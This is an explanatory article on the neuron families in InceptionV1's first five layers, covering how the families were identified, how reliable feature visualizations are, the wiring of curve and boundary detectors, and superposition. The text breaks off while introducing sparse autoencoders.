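# Neuron Families in InceptionV1's Early Vision and the Claim That Its Circuits Can Be Understood

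## The network, how its neurons were sorted, and what was claimed

InceptionV1 is a neural network that classifies photographs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, most of them at Google, built it for the 2014 ImageNet contest, which it won. Programs in the contest had to assign each picture to one of 1,000 classes. In 2020 Chris Olah and five colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published an overview of early vision in this network. They sorted the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families of similar detectors, such as those for edges, color contrasts, curves, and the boundaries of objects. The overview and a companion essay, *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), became the main early evidence that people can work out how a neural network operates by studying its internal parts.

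### Layers, weights and neurons

A picture enters InceptionV1 as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A convolutional layer runs small filters over that grid. A filter in the first layer covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, so it consists of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers, which are its weights. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant b, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols:

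activation = ReLU(w·x + b) = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₄₇x₁₄₇ + b)

A bright pixel raises the activation where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right produces a large number (it "fires") where the patch is bright on the left and dark on the right, so it detects one kind of vertical edge. The layer applies the same 147 weights at 112 × 112 positions across the image. Olah's team counts all 12,544 results as one neuron, which other researchers call a "unit" or "channel".

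Each later layer does the same sums on the activations of the layer before it, ending with the final scores for the 1,000 classes. Training sets the weights without anyone choosing them, adjusting them little by little over about 1.2 million labeled photographs to improve the network's answers, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a given neuron detects.

The five layers of the overview have these sizes, which match the design that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) published in *Going deeper with convolutions*:

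| Layer | Filter size | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 |
| mixed3a | parallel branches: 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, pooling | 256 |
| mixed3b | parallel branches: 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, pooling | 480 |

Pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighborhood. The network has around 10,000 neurons, and the overview covers roughly a tenth of them. Olah's team began with the early layers because they are easier to study, with few neurons and only a handful of layers between those neurons and the pixels.

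### How the team sorted the neurons

For each neuron, the researchers could look at an image optimized to excite it, real photographs that excite it, its weights from the previous layer, and its weights to the next layer.

The optimized image is called a feature visualization. To make one, a researcher starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Without further constraints, the result is high-frequency noise that excites the neuron strongly but looks like no recognizable object or pattern. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article that Olah cowrote, describes remedies such as penalizing sharp differences between neighboring pixels, or shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step to favor patterns that still excite the neuron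 after those changes. Every remedy also adds an assumption about what an image should look like, and the stronger the remedy, the harder it is to tell which parts of the picture came from the neuron.

The photographs, or dataset examples, have a different weakness, which is that many features appear together in them. If a neuron fires for pictures of dogs, it may be detecting a head, a snout, or a texture that happens to occur on heads, and more dog pictures won't show which. Optimization can separate these possibilities, since an image that starts as noise contains only what the procedure put there. But it can mislead too. For one neuron in the layer mixed4a, just beyond early vision, a single visualization showed what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then generated several visualizations and forced them to differ. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the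 neuron responded mostly to fur. The photographs that made it fire included one of a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur.

The weights are a separate kind of evidence because they involve no choice of images. A small grid of weights connects two neurons in neighboring layers, with one weight for each relative position, or 25 for a 5×5 filter. Olah's team ranked connections by their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and readers of the overview can click on any neuron to see its 50 strongest connections in each direction. If a neuron's strongest inputs detect short curve segments, and the weights place those segments along an arc, that supports the name "curve detector". It is further support if circle detectors in the next layer draw on the neuron. The weights shown are approximate for many neurons in mixed3a and mixed3b, which sit behind a bottleneck,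 a 1×1 convolution that reduces the previous layer to fewer channels before the larger filter runs. For these neurons, the team multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU between them.

The project grew out of Olah's wish to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. Some neurons later became the subject of entire articles, while many others got a few minutes of attention.

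An automatic method already existed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, put together Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the regions that show particular objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors. For each neuron their program finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, marks the image regions above that level (call them M), and compares them with the regions L that carry a given label:

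IoU = (area where M and L overlap) / (area that M and L cover together)

The program assigns each neuron the label with the highest score, provided the score exceeds 0.04. Anyone who reruns it will get the same label, whereas two researchers might judge the same neuron differently. But the program can only choose labels from Broden, which has none for simple shapes such as a curve at a certain angle. Bau and colleagues saw the effect of this limitation when they asked human raters to judge the labels for AlexNet, an older image classifier. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels in the highest convolutional layer but only 37% in the lowest, compared with 91% and 82% of labels written by humans.

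Olah's team had the same problem in mixed3b. Network Dissection matched neuron 372 most closely with cats, while the researchers thought it detected whiskers that point left. Cats have whiskers, so the neuron's activity did overlap with cats, but the label was still wrong. The whisker interpretation is also a judgment, with no score attached. Network Dissection también weakly matched many apparent curve and boundary detectors to objects that such an early layer could hardly recognize.

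Bau and colleagues gave one good reason for sorting individual neurons by showing that they match human concepts far more often than random combinations of neurons do. They replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those neurons, using a rotation that later layers could undo exactly, so no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%.

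### What Olah and his colleagues claimed

The overview describes its neuron families as "ad-hoc". Its authors suspect that some are real, while many others are categories of convenience or ones they have little confidence in. They meant the families to help researchers find their way around the network. They followed the example of Mendeleev, who arranged the chemical elements before any theory could justify the arrangement, and left open whether a better taxonomy exists.

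*Zoom In* goes much further. Olah and colleagues propose that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, where a feature corresponds to a direction, either a single neuron or a weighted combination of several. Weights connect features into circuits. They write that both features and circuits "can be rigorously studied and understood". They also claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which is a separate question. They label all this speculative and cite Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, of which the first two lasted and the third was badly wrong. They also propose a test that is far stricter than finding a plausible name for a neuron: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are edited.

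The numbers come from Olah's talk at CVPR 2020, a computer vision conference. According to his slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the team understood about 3,000 of about 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. The slides include no test for "quite well". If early vision means the same five layers, 80% is about 845 neurons, with about 210 left over. The other 2,150 or so understood neurons would then be among the nearly 9,000 in later layers, a rate of about one in four, far lower than in early vision. Olah also wrote in the slides that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network" and posed fully understanding just one as a challenge.

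Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were a clear obstacle from the start. The standard example is neuron 55 in the later layer mixed4e, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The visualizations show each of these distinctly, so a subtle shared property doesn't explain the neuron's responses.

Neurons with several meanings make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, each meaning of the first could matter to each meaning of the second. That makes 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine them one at a time because they all share the same weights. A strong positive weight might exist because car windows are evidence for cars, but it also makes whatever else the earlier neuron detects count as evidence for whatever else the later one detects, whether or not that is useful to the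 network. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks mix features in this way to represent more features than they have neurons, which they called superposition.

### Whether feature visualizations can be trusted

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned the same year that interpretability research relied too heavily on intuition and risked "illusory progress". Feature visualization was an obvious target because its striking pictures can persuade people that they understand something when they don't. Researchers can measure whether people do understand.

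Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested people on InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that excite a neuron strongly and nine that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time when the images were synthetic, against 50% for guessing. When the images were ordinary photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Photographs also worked better in a second experiment with 23 people, by 91% to 72%, and experts and laypeople did not differ significantly. Participants did not do significantly better on neurons the researchers had picked for looking interpretable than on random ones, so cherry-picking seems a minor worry.

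These scores are close to the maximum because the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's range. The task may also be easier than it looks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar trial in which the weakly exciting images clearly show that the neuron does not detect corn, so a person can choose correctly without knowing what it does detect. Three of Borowski's participants said that the weakly exciting images were important to their decisions.

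Feature visualizations did worse in a harder test. Their supposed advantage is that they isolate what causes a neuron to fire, and Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and asked which copy would excite the neuron more. Each square was filled with the average color of the pixels it covered. Over more than 12,000 trials with 323 online workers and two experts, people with feature visualizations got about 67% right, compared with 60% for people with no reference images. That is a small gain for a method that is supposed to show causes. People with dataset examples did as well as those with feature visualizations, and always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scores 63%.

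Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) also challenged the method in *Don't trust your eyes*. They inserted a small circuit into InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimization. The circuit might pass on the activation of a feather neuron when the input is a photograph and that of a donut neuron when it is synthetic. The visualization then shows a donut, although the neuron responds to feathers in every real picture. When the researchers did this to the entire last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This proves only that a visualization can fail to match a neuron's behavior, since nobody had tampered with the network that Olah's team studied.

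They then tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They fed the visualization of a class, such as cats, back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those that real cat photographs produce. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two matched about as poorly as the activations for cat photographs and pictures of some other class. However, the experiment used only visualizations of neurons in the last layer, and did not test those of early neurons, which have only a few layers of computation behind them.

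Geirhos and colleagues' mathematical argument applies to every layer. At best, optimization finds the images that maximize and minimize a neuron's activation f. A person who knows these two values and guesses the midpoint for every other image will never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any neuron there is another function with the same extremes on which the person's prediction is wrong by at least that much. The theorem applies to someone who has only the extremes, whereas Olah's team also had the weights and the photographs. The theorem therefore does not refute their sorting, but it does rule out basing a label on the visualization alone.

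The pictures are still unreliable. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that current methods often produce unrecognizable images full of repetitive patterns, so they proposed a new method.

Olah's team had already answered this criticism in the overview. They compared a visualization to a variable name in a computer program, which replaces an arbitrary number with something people can remember, and said they did not mean to claim that it captures everything the neuron does. This is a fair defense of visualizations as labels, but the same researchers also used them as evidence. *Zoom In* presents visualization as the first of seven arguments that curve detectors really detect curves, on the ground that everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. It calls visualization plus dataset examples "already quite a strong argument", which looks too generous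 after the occlusion experiment.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm hypotheses about it, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. Sorting a thousand neurons into provisional families is exploration. To establish that a family detects what its name suggests, a researcher needs tests that could show it doesn't.

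## How each layer builds its families from the one before

A neuron can respond only to the patch of the image that its own filter and the filters before it cover. InceptionV1's filter sizes and step lengths make this patch 7 pixels wide in conv2d0, 11 in conv2d1, 19 in conv2d2, 59 in mixed3a and 91 in mixed3b. The first layers can therefore detect only short edges and small areas of color. Later layers can detect larger shapes because their filters cover enough of these pieces to combine them.

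### Edges and color contrasts

The 64 neurons of conv2d0 take in raw pixels, and most are Gabor filters or color-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter has stripes of positive and negative weights at some angle, so it fires where light and dark in the image line up with those stripes. A color-contrast detector fires where one side of its image patch is one color and the other side is a roughly complementary color, such as blue next to yellow. *Distill*, a summary of the overview in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, puts the two families together at 85% of the layer.

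Olah's team found these families in the first layer of every vision model they looked at, but the ones in InceptionV1 are messier. They guess that the training signal, which passes backward from the output, reached the earliest layers only weakly. InceptionV1 predates batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, and the wide use of Adam, a method for adjusting the weights. Both make deep networks easier to train. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives some support for the guess, showing that the first-layer weights are cleaner in a later version of InceptionV1 that uses batch normalization. Szegedy's team had worried about the same problem when they designed the network, and added extra classifiers partway up to strengthen the signal.

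The filters in conv2d1 are 1×1, so each neuron computes a weighted sum of the conv2d0 neurons at a single position. It can't combine features from different positions, but it can combine detectors for different versions of the same feature. The main result is the complex Gabor, which combines Gabor filters from conv2d0 to detect an edge at some angle regardless of which side is dark. This works because those filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other.

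Suppose a is the brightness on the left of a patch and b is the brightness on the right. One Gabor filter computes ReLU(a − b), its negative computes ReLU(b − a), and the complex Gabor adds the two. With invented numbers:

| (a, b) | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single filter applied directly to the pixels could respond only to the two kinds of edge. To output 1 for each kind and 0 for an evenly bright patch, it would need a bias of at least 2, and then it would respond most strongly to a patch that is dark all over. The network needs one layer to detect each kind of edge and another to combine the results.

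Real complex Gabors take input from several Gabor filters at similar angles. They also tolerate small shifts in the edge, and the 3×3 pooling step between the two layers should help with that.

*Zoom In* calls this pattern "unioning over cases". Its main example comes from much later in the network, where some neurons detect dog heads facing left, others detect dog heads facing right, and neurons in a later layer respond to either. The left and right detectors also inhibit each other, which sharpens the distinction before the network discards it.

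Neuroscientists had long known of similar cells in the mammalian visual cortex. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) describes the brain's simple cells as roughly a linear filter, usually like a Gabor, followed by a threshold such as a ReLU. Complex cells also respond to stripes of a particular angle and width, but their response depends little on the stripes' exact position.

The rest of conv2d1, the second layer, includes less selective color-contrast detectors and detectors for coarser patterns. Olah's team could not place neuron 44 in any family. Gorton (2024) later analyzed the layer in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Gorton found that neuron 44 contributes to several features, including brightness gradients at various angles, color contrast and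 complex Gabors, so no single description fits it.

### Lines, corners and small curves

The 3×3 filters of conv2d2 can combine conv2d1's detectors at neighboring positions. About a quarter of the layer's 192 neurons are line detectors, which respond more to one long line than to a Gabor pattern. Others detect tiny curves, corners or diverging lines, and one detects very small circles. The layer also has many color and texture detectors, including some for hatching and some for one color surrounded by its opposite.

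The position of each weight determines the shape a neuron detects. In the circuit for a small circle, the positive weights at each position go to edges perpendicular to a line from the filter's center, so the neuron responds to horizontal edges above the center and vertical edges to its right. Together these edges form a ring. If the positive weights go to edges parallel to those lines instead, the neuron detects lines that spread out from the center.

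All of these shape detectors fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shape, because each neuron adds up evidence from the shape's parts. This is one reason a name like "corner detector" is only approximate.

Color also affects some line detectors. A horizontal line detector has positive weights from horizontal color contrasts of every hue and negative weights from vertical ones. It therefore fires more strongly when the line separates two colors, largely regardless of which colors they are.

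Most of these shapes come in rotated copies. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* calls this property equivariance, meaning that rotating the image has about the same effect as swapping one neuron in the family for another. The weights rotate along with the shape, so a researcher who understands one circuit largely understands the whole family. But some families lack a neuron for a certain angle, and some neurons are wired slightly differently from the rest.

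A line looks the same after half a turn, a hatch pattern after a quarter turn, and a curve only after a full turn. Yet some families that respond to curves repeat after half a turn. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) traces this to a part of the network's representation of curves that varies with twice the angle, and so has the same value at 30° and 210°.

### Circles, triangles and the absence of color

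The 256 neurons of mixed3a receive conv2d2's activations through four parallel branches and detect a much wider range of features than conv2d2 does. Small-circle and eye detectors combine conv2d2's tiny-curve detectors with its circle detector, with each curve positioned where it would form part of the ring.

Triangle detectors combine lines in a similar way. Their name is a little misleading because it describes what excites them most, which is a poor guide to how the network uses a neuron. Later layers often seem to use them as general detectors of several edges at once, or combine them with many other neurons to detect convex boundaries.

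Black-and-white detectors fire when color is absent. Earlier color neurons compare one color with another, but from mixed3a onward many compare a color with the absence of color. The circuit for a black-and-white detector is simple. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from color detectors, so it roughly computes NOT(color 1 OR color 2 OR …).

Here is a version with two color detectors and invented weights:

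activation = ReLU(1 − 2c₁ − 2c₂)

With no color, both c₁ and c₂ are 0 and the activation is 1. If either color detector has an activation of 1, the sum is −1 or lower, and the ReLU turns it into 0. A faint color, with c₁ = 0.2, leaves an activation of 0.6, so the real neuron can output intermediate values that a strict NOT could not. This version needs the positive bias of 1 because, with only negative weights and no bias, the activation would always be 0.

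A related family of nine neurons detects black and white on one side of the patch and color on the other. All nine are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) put the probability of all nine being there by chance at less than one in 100 million. In the next layer, neuron 208 combines several of these detectors, at different angles, to detect a black-and-white center surrounded by color.

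### High-low frequency detectors

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly an image changes from one point to the next. Fine texture has a high frequency, while a smooth or blurry surface has a low one. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a fire when one side of the patch has high frequency and the other has low frequency.

Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) had not expected to find the neurons they describe in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. The family therefore helps test whether researchers who sort neurons by eye recognize only features they already have in mind. But the idea was not entirely new, since Entezari and Bair (2019) had already found neurons in AlexNet that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* describes neurons in the mouse visual cortex that respond to similar differences.

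The photographs that excite these neurons often show a detailed object, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head or the metal lattice of a microphone, in front of an out-of-focus background. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The neurons therefore detect a change in texture, whether or not it is the edge of an object.

To test this, Schubert's team generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded only to a limited range of angles, and the family covered the full circle. These images are better evidence than the photographs because they contain no feathers or microphones that could explain the response.

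The weights reveal how the neurons work. Neuron 110, for example, has inputs from conv2d2 that mostly fall into two groups: those with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and those with the opposite arrangement. The same two groups of conv2d2 neurons supply all the high-low frequency detectors. Schubert's team confirmed this with a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights using a few components. For detector d, position p and input neuron i, the approximation is:

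W(d, p, i) ≈ hᵢ · s(d, p) + lᵢ · t(d, p)

The values hᵢ and lᵢ give the strength of input neuron i in each group. They can't be negative and are the same for every detector. The values s and t can have either sign and show where each detector has excitation and inhibition.

The researchers tested the groups on images with just one frequency. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of angle. The two spatial patterns are also nearly opposite, with negative weights for low frequency wherever a detector has positive weights for high frequency.

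A simplified detector with only two positions and invented weights of 1 and −1 would compute:

activation = ReLU(H_left − H_right − L_left + L_right)

H and L are the activations of the high- and low-frequency groups. Fine texture on the left and a smooth surface on the right give 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Fine texture on both sides gives 0, as does a smooth surface on both sides. Swapping the two sides gives −2, which the ReLU sets to 0, so detecting that case takes a second neuron with the weights reversed.

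The detectors do not seem to inherit their direction from neuron 181 of conv2d2. This neuron looked like a possible source because it detects contrasts in texture and has a spatial structure of its own. If the detectors used that structure, the neuron's weights to neuron 70 of mixed3a should form a positive stripe down the middle, but they have the pattern of an ordinary high-frequency input.

The high-frequency group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colors appear on the high-frequency side of the feature visualizations. "High-low frequency" describes most of what these neurons detect, but an exact description would have to include some color.

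### Boundaries, curves, fur and heads

The 480 neurons of mixed3b take in all of mixed3a's activations. Some still detect simple color patterns, while others detect very small heads or the boundaries of objects.

Boundary detectors combine several kinds of evidence. Neuron 345, which detects vertical boundaries, has strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors along a vertical line. It also takes input from detectors for edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines. An edge could be a stripe on a shirt, and a change of texture could occur within one object, but both in the same place are better evidence than either alone that an object ends there.

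Neuron 345 responds similarly whether the fine texture is on the left or the right, because it has positive weights from detectors of both kinds. Complex Gabor neurons use the same union over cases, but for brightness instead of texture. Schubert's team found the same arrangement in neurons 376, 368 and 151. Negative weights from high-low frequency detectors also help by reducing the activation when a boundary appears in a place that should be continuous.

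Schubert and colleagues call boundary detection by far the main use of high-low frequency detectors in mixed3b. But of the 20 mixed3b neurons with the strongest weights from this family, only eight help to detect boundaries. The family also contributes to detectors for bumps, lines, curves and textures. Boundary detection may well be the largest single use, but the ranking measures only the size of the weights, not how much a boundary detector's activation would change without these inputs.

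Neuron 376 responds to boundaries, but more strongly when there is fur on one side. Gorton's sparse autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same angle. The family label correctly described the neuron's main role but left out its stronger response to fur.

Another large group detects shapes made of curves, including circles, spirals, S-shapes and divots, which are sharp curves that stick out. It also detects what Olah's team call evolutes, in which the curves face away from the center. The circuits for circles and evolutes both arrange curve detectors from mixed3a around a center, and differ in which way the curves face. The curve detectors combine smaller curves along an arc, and researchers have tested them far more thoroughly than any other family.

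All 30 of mixed3b's curve-related neurons are in its 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. A larger filter helps detect curves, but *Branch Specialization* points out that this can't be the whole explanation, because the 5×5 branch of mixed3a specializes in color and has no curve detectors. When Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on all of mixed3b, the features were less confined to the 5×5 branch than the neurons are. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

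Oriented fur detectors respond to fur that parts, like hair on a head. They combine simpler fur detectors from mixed3a at angles that converge. These neurons probably exist because the model was trained on ImageNet, whose classes include over a hundred breeds of dog.

Many mixed3b neurons fit none of these families. Some seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things, so neither a simple visual pattern nor an object's name describes them well. Olah's team called this frustrating. The taxonomy is limited because it can include a neuron even when no one can say what that neuron detects.

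In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) tried to recover the families in mixed3b automatically. The method learns features from the network's activations for rotated and mirrored copies of each image, and treats two features as similar if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. The features formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah's team had chosen by hand. Rotated copies of a feature were bound to cluster together because the similarity measure ignores rotation. The separation between different families is more informative, because the method doesn't specify which families should exist. However, Gorton judged the match from a two-dimensional map of the features, without a numerical score.

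### What the weight diagrams leave out

A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b connects to 256 neurons in mixed3a. The diagrams in the overview show only a handful of these connections, and even the longer list of 50 leaves out 206. Most of the missing weights are small, but many small weights can add up. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say they don't know how much of a neuron's behavior those weights explain, but suspect the weights matter for polysemantic neurons.

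The diagrams also skip the bottlenecks in mixed3a and mixed3b, such as the one that reduces 256 channels to 32 in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. Multiplying the weights on either side of a bottleneck's ReLU can misrepresent a neuron. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − y) + z. The combined weights describe it as x − y + z, so y appears to inhibit the neuron in every case. But if x = 0, y = 1 and z = 1, the neuron computes 1, while the combined weights give 0.

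By Szegedy's figures, the bottlenecks of the two mixed layers contain 272 channels, none of which are among the overview's 1,056 neurons. *Visualizing Weights* describes bottleneck channels as often polysemantic, which is a practical reason to skip them. It also means that the count of early-vision neurons leaves out some that are especially hard to interpret.

The error can be much worse when researchers multiply weights across several layers. Neuron 89 of conv2d2 strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that supply boundary detector 345. But the combined weights from neuron 89 to neuron 345 are close to zero, because neuron 89's effects through detectors facing opposite ways cancel. The same cancellation occurs in the complex Gabor example, where removing the ReLUs turns ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) into (a − b) + (b − a), which is zero for every image. A researcher who looked only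 at the combined weights would wrongly conclude that the boundary detector ignores high-frequency texture, which is one of its main cues.

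## How the claim was tested on curve detectors, and what later methods changed

Ten neurons in mixed3b detect curves, each at a different angle. Olah's team chose this family as a test because it lies between features that most researchers accept, such as edge detectors, and features that many doubt, such as detectors for ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the pixels to trace every connection back to the image. The team expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

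### The wiring of a curve detector

A curve detector in mixed3b responds best to an arc with a radius of about 60 pixels. Its main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a, each connected to it by a 5×5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that when an input neuron responds best to about the same angle as the curve detector, the positive weights between them form an arc in the shape of the detector's curve. The detector therefore adds up evidence for smaller curves tangent to its own curve at each point along it.

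If the input neuron prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. These negative weights help distinguish a U from an arch, which short lines alone can't do because the bottom of a U and the top of an arch are both roughly horizontal. The curve detectors in mixed3a also fire weakly for their preferred curve turned upside down. Those in mixed3b don't, and the negative weights could explain why. Suppose a mixed3a detector for U shapes has activation u, one for arches has activation n, and each outputs 1 for its own shape and 0.3 for the other. A neuron that computes ReLU(u − n) then outputs 0.7 for a U and 0 for an arch, because 0.3 − 1 is negative.

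As in other families, the weights rotate with the preferred shape. Each detector also has many small weights whose role the team could not explain.

### The evidence that they detect curves

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The arguments drew on feature visualizations, photographs, drawings, rotated photographs, the wiring, the later neurons that use the detectors, and a version of the circuit with handwritten weights.

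The visualizations show curves even when the procedure is set to produce varied images. The photographs that excite the neurons most also contain curves at the expected angle, but many of the top images for neuron 379 are clocks, so they could mislead. Nick Cammarata, who did much of the detailed work on this family, therefore sorted over 800 images for that neuron by hand, without seeing how strongly each one excited it. The four groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45° from the preferred angle, and images with no curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation, with good curves at the top and curves at the wrong angle at the bottom.

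However, the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and across ImageNet most of the images that count as curves excite it weakly or not at all. The team argued that strong activations matter more to the rest of the network, so they multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total output.

The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had put in the other two groups. The team blamed labeling errors and noise. To support this, they drew pictures of the mixed3a features that had made the neuron fire, and the pictures showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This check is partly circular, because the inputs to a curve detector are mostly line and curve detectors, so a picture of their contributions will tend to contain lines and curves.

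For a cleaner test, the team varied the angle and curvature of simple drawn curves. The best curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the neurons' average on ImageNet. Color and brightness made little difference. The neurons also responded somewhat to straight edges at certain angles, and to corners with one arm running along the preferred curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded off a corner, which is good evidence that the neurons respond to roundness and not just to edges in the right places. But barely visible changes in a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so knowing that a neuron is a curve detector lets us predict its response to a particular image only roughly.

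When the team rotated a photograph that excited one detector, that detector's activation gradually fell while the next one's rose. Olah and colleagues concluded that the family covers all 360 degrees, but the tests with drawings showed that the ten neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles. "Double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two very different angles, fill part of the gaps.

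The sixth argument is that neurons taking input from the family detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and their weights arrange the curves to form those shapes. It is harder to judge what neurons detect in later layers. Neuron 406 in mixed4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but in photographs it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

Olah's team conceded that a curve detector might still respond rarely or weakly to something else. Drawings and rotated photographs of curves can't rule this out, because they contain only curves and closely related shapes. A second trigger would have to show up in a broad sample of photographs, where the team left the 45% of output unexplained, or in the weights, where it left many small ones unexplained.

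### A circuit written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) put their understanding to a harder test by rebuilding the circuit from scratch. One of the researchers chose the weights without looking at InceptionV1's. According to Olah's conference slides, the rebuilt circuit had hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights.

The program could be small because the same rule applies at each step. Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, then into detectors for lines and small curves, and finally into full curve detectors. Each time, the positive weights run along the shape that the new neuron should detect, and the program repeats the pattern at other angles. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah wrote that the original circuit had about 50,000 parameters and was the largest anyone had reverse-engineered. Olah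 also estimated that symmetry can simplify circuits in early vision by a factor of up to 50. A 50-fold reduction would leave about 1,000 separate weights to understand.

The researchers compared the two sets of detectors on drawn curves, and the hand-written neurons responded much like the natural ones over a range of radii and angles. They handled colors and textures less well than the natural ones. This fits InceptionV1's wiring, where the shape detectors also take input from neurons for color and texture. The hand-written version reproduces mainly the part that handles shape.

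The test shows that the rule the team read from the weights is enough to detect drawn curves, but InceptionV1 may also rely on other things. Drawn curves are also the easy case, since curves in photographs are hard for conventional programs to find. A stricter test would replace InceptionV1's natural curve detectors with the hand-written ones and measure how many more photographs the model misclassifies.

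Olah also reported an edit of the kind *Zoom In* had proposed as a test, made to a later part of the network that handles dogs and other animals. Removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify right-facing animals, as the team's account of the circuit predicts.

### Features that share neurons

Curve detectors are a favorable case because each has one main meaning. Layer mixed4c has a clear car detector, with positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of its patch and from window detectors at the top. In the next layer, however, the car signal goes to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues give this as their example of superposition. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't come from a failure to tell them apart.

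A simplified example shows how mixing can save neurons. Suppose neuron A fires for a dog facing left, neuron B fires for a dog facing right, and a car makes both fire. Three neurons in the following layer can then recover all three features:

| Image patch | A | B | Dog facing left: ReLU(A − B) | Dog facing right: ReLU(B − A) | Car: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
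| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two neurons store three features, and the scheme fails only in the last row, where two dogs in the same patch look like a car. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together.

In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described small artificial networks that behave this way. When every feature was present all the time, a network stored only as many features as it had dimensions. As the features became rarer, it stored more, up to five in two dimensions. Olah suspects that neurons with a single clear meaning represent especially common or important features, while rarer features are in superposition. If so, anyone who classifies a network's neurons one at a time will tend to miss the rare features.

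Sparse autoencoders can find such features. They approximate the list x of a layer's activations at one position as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

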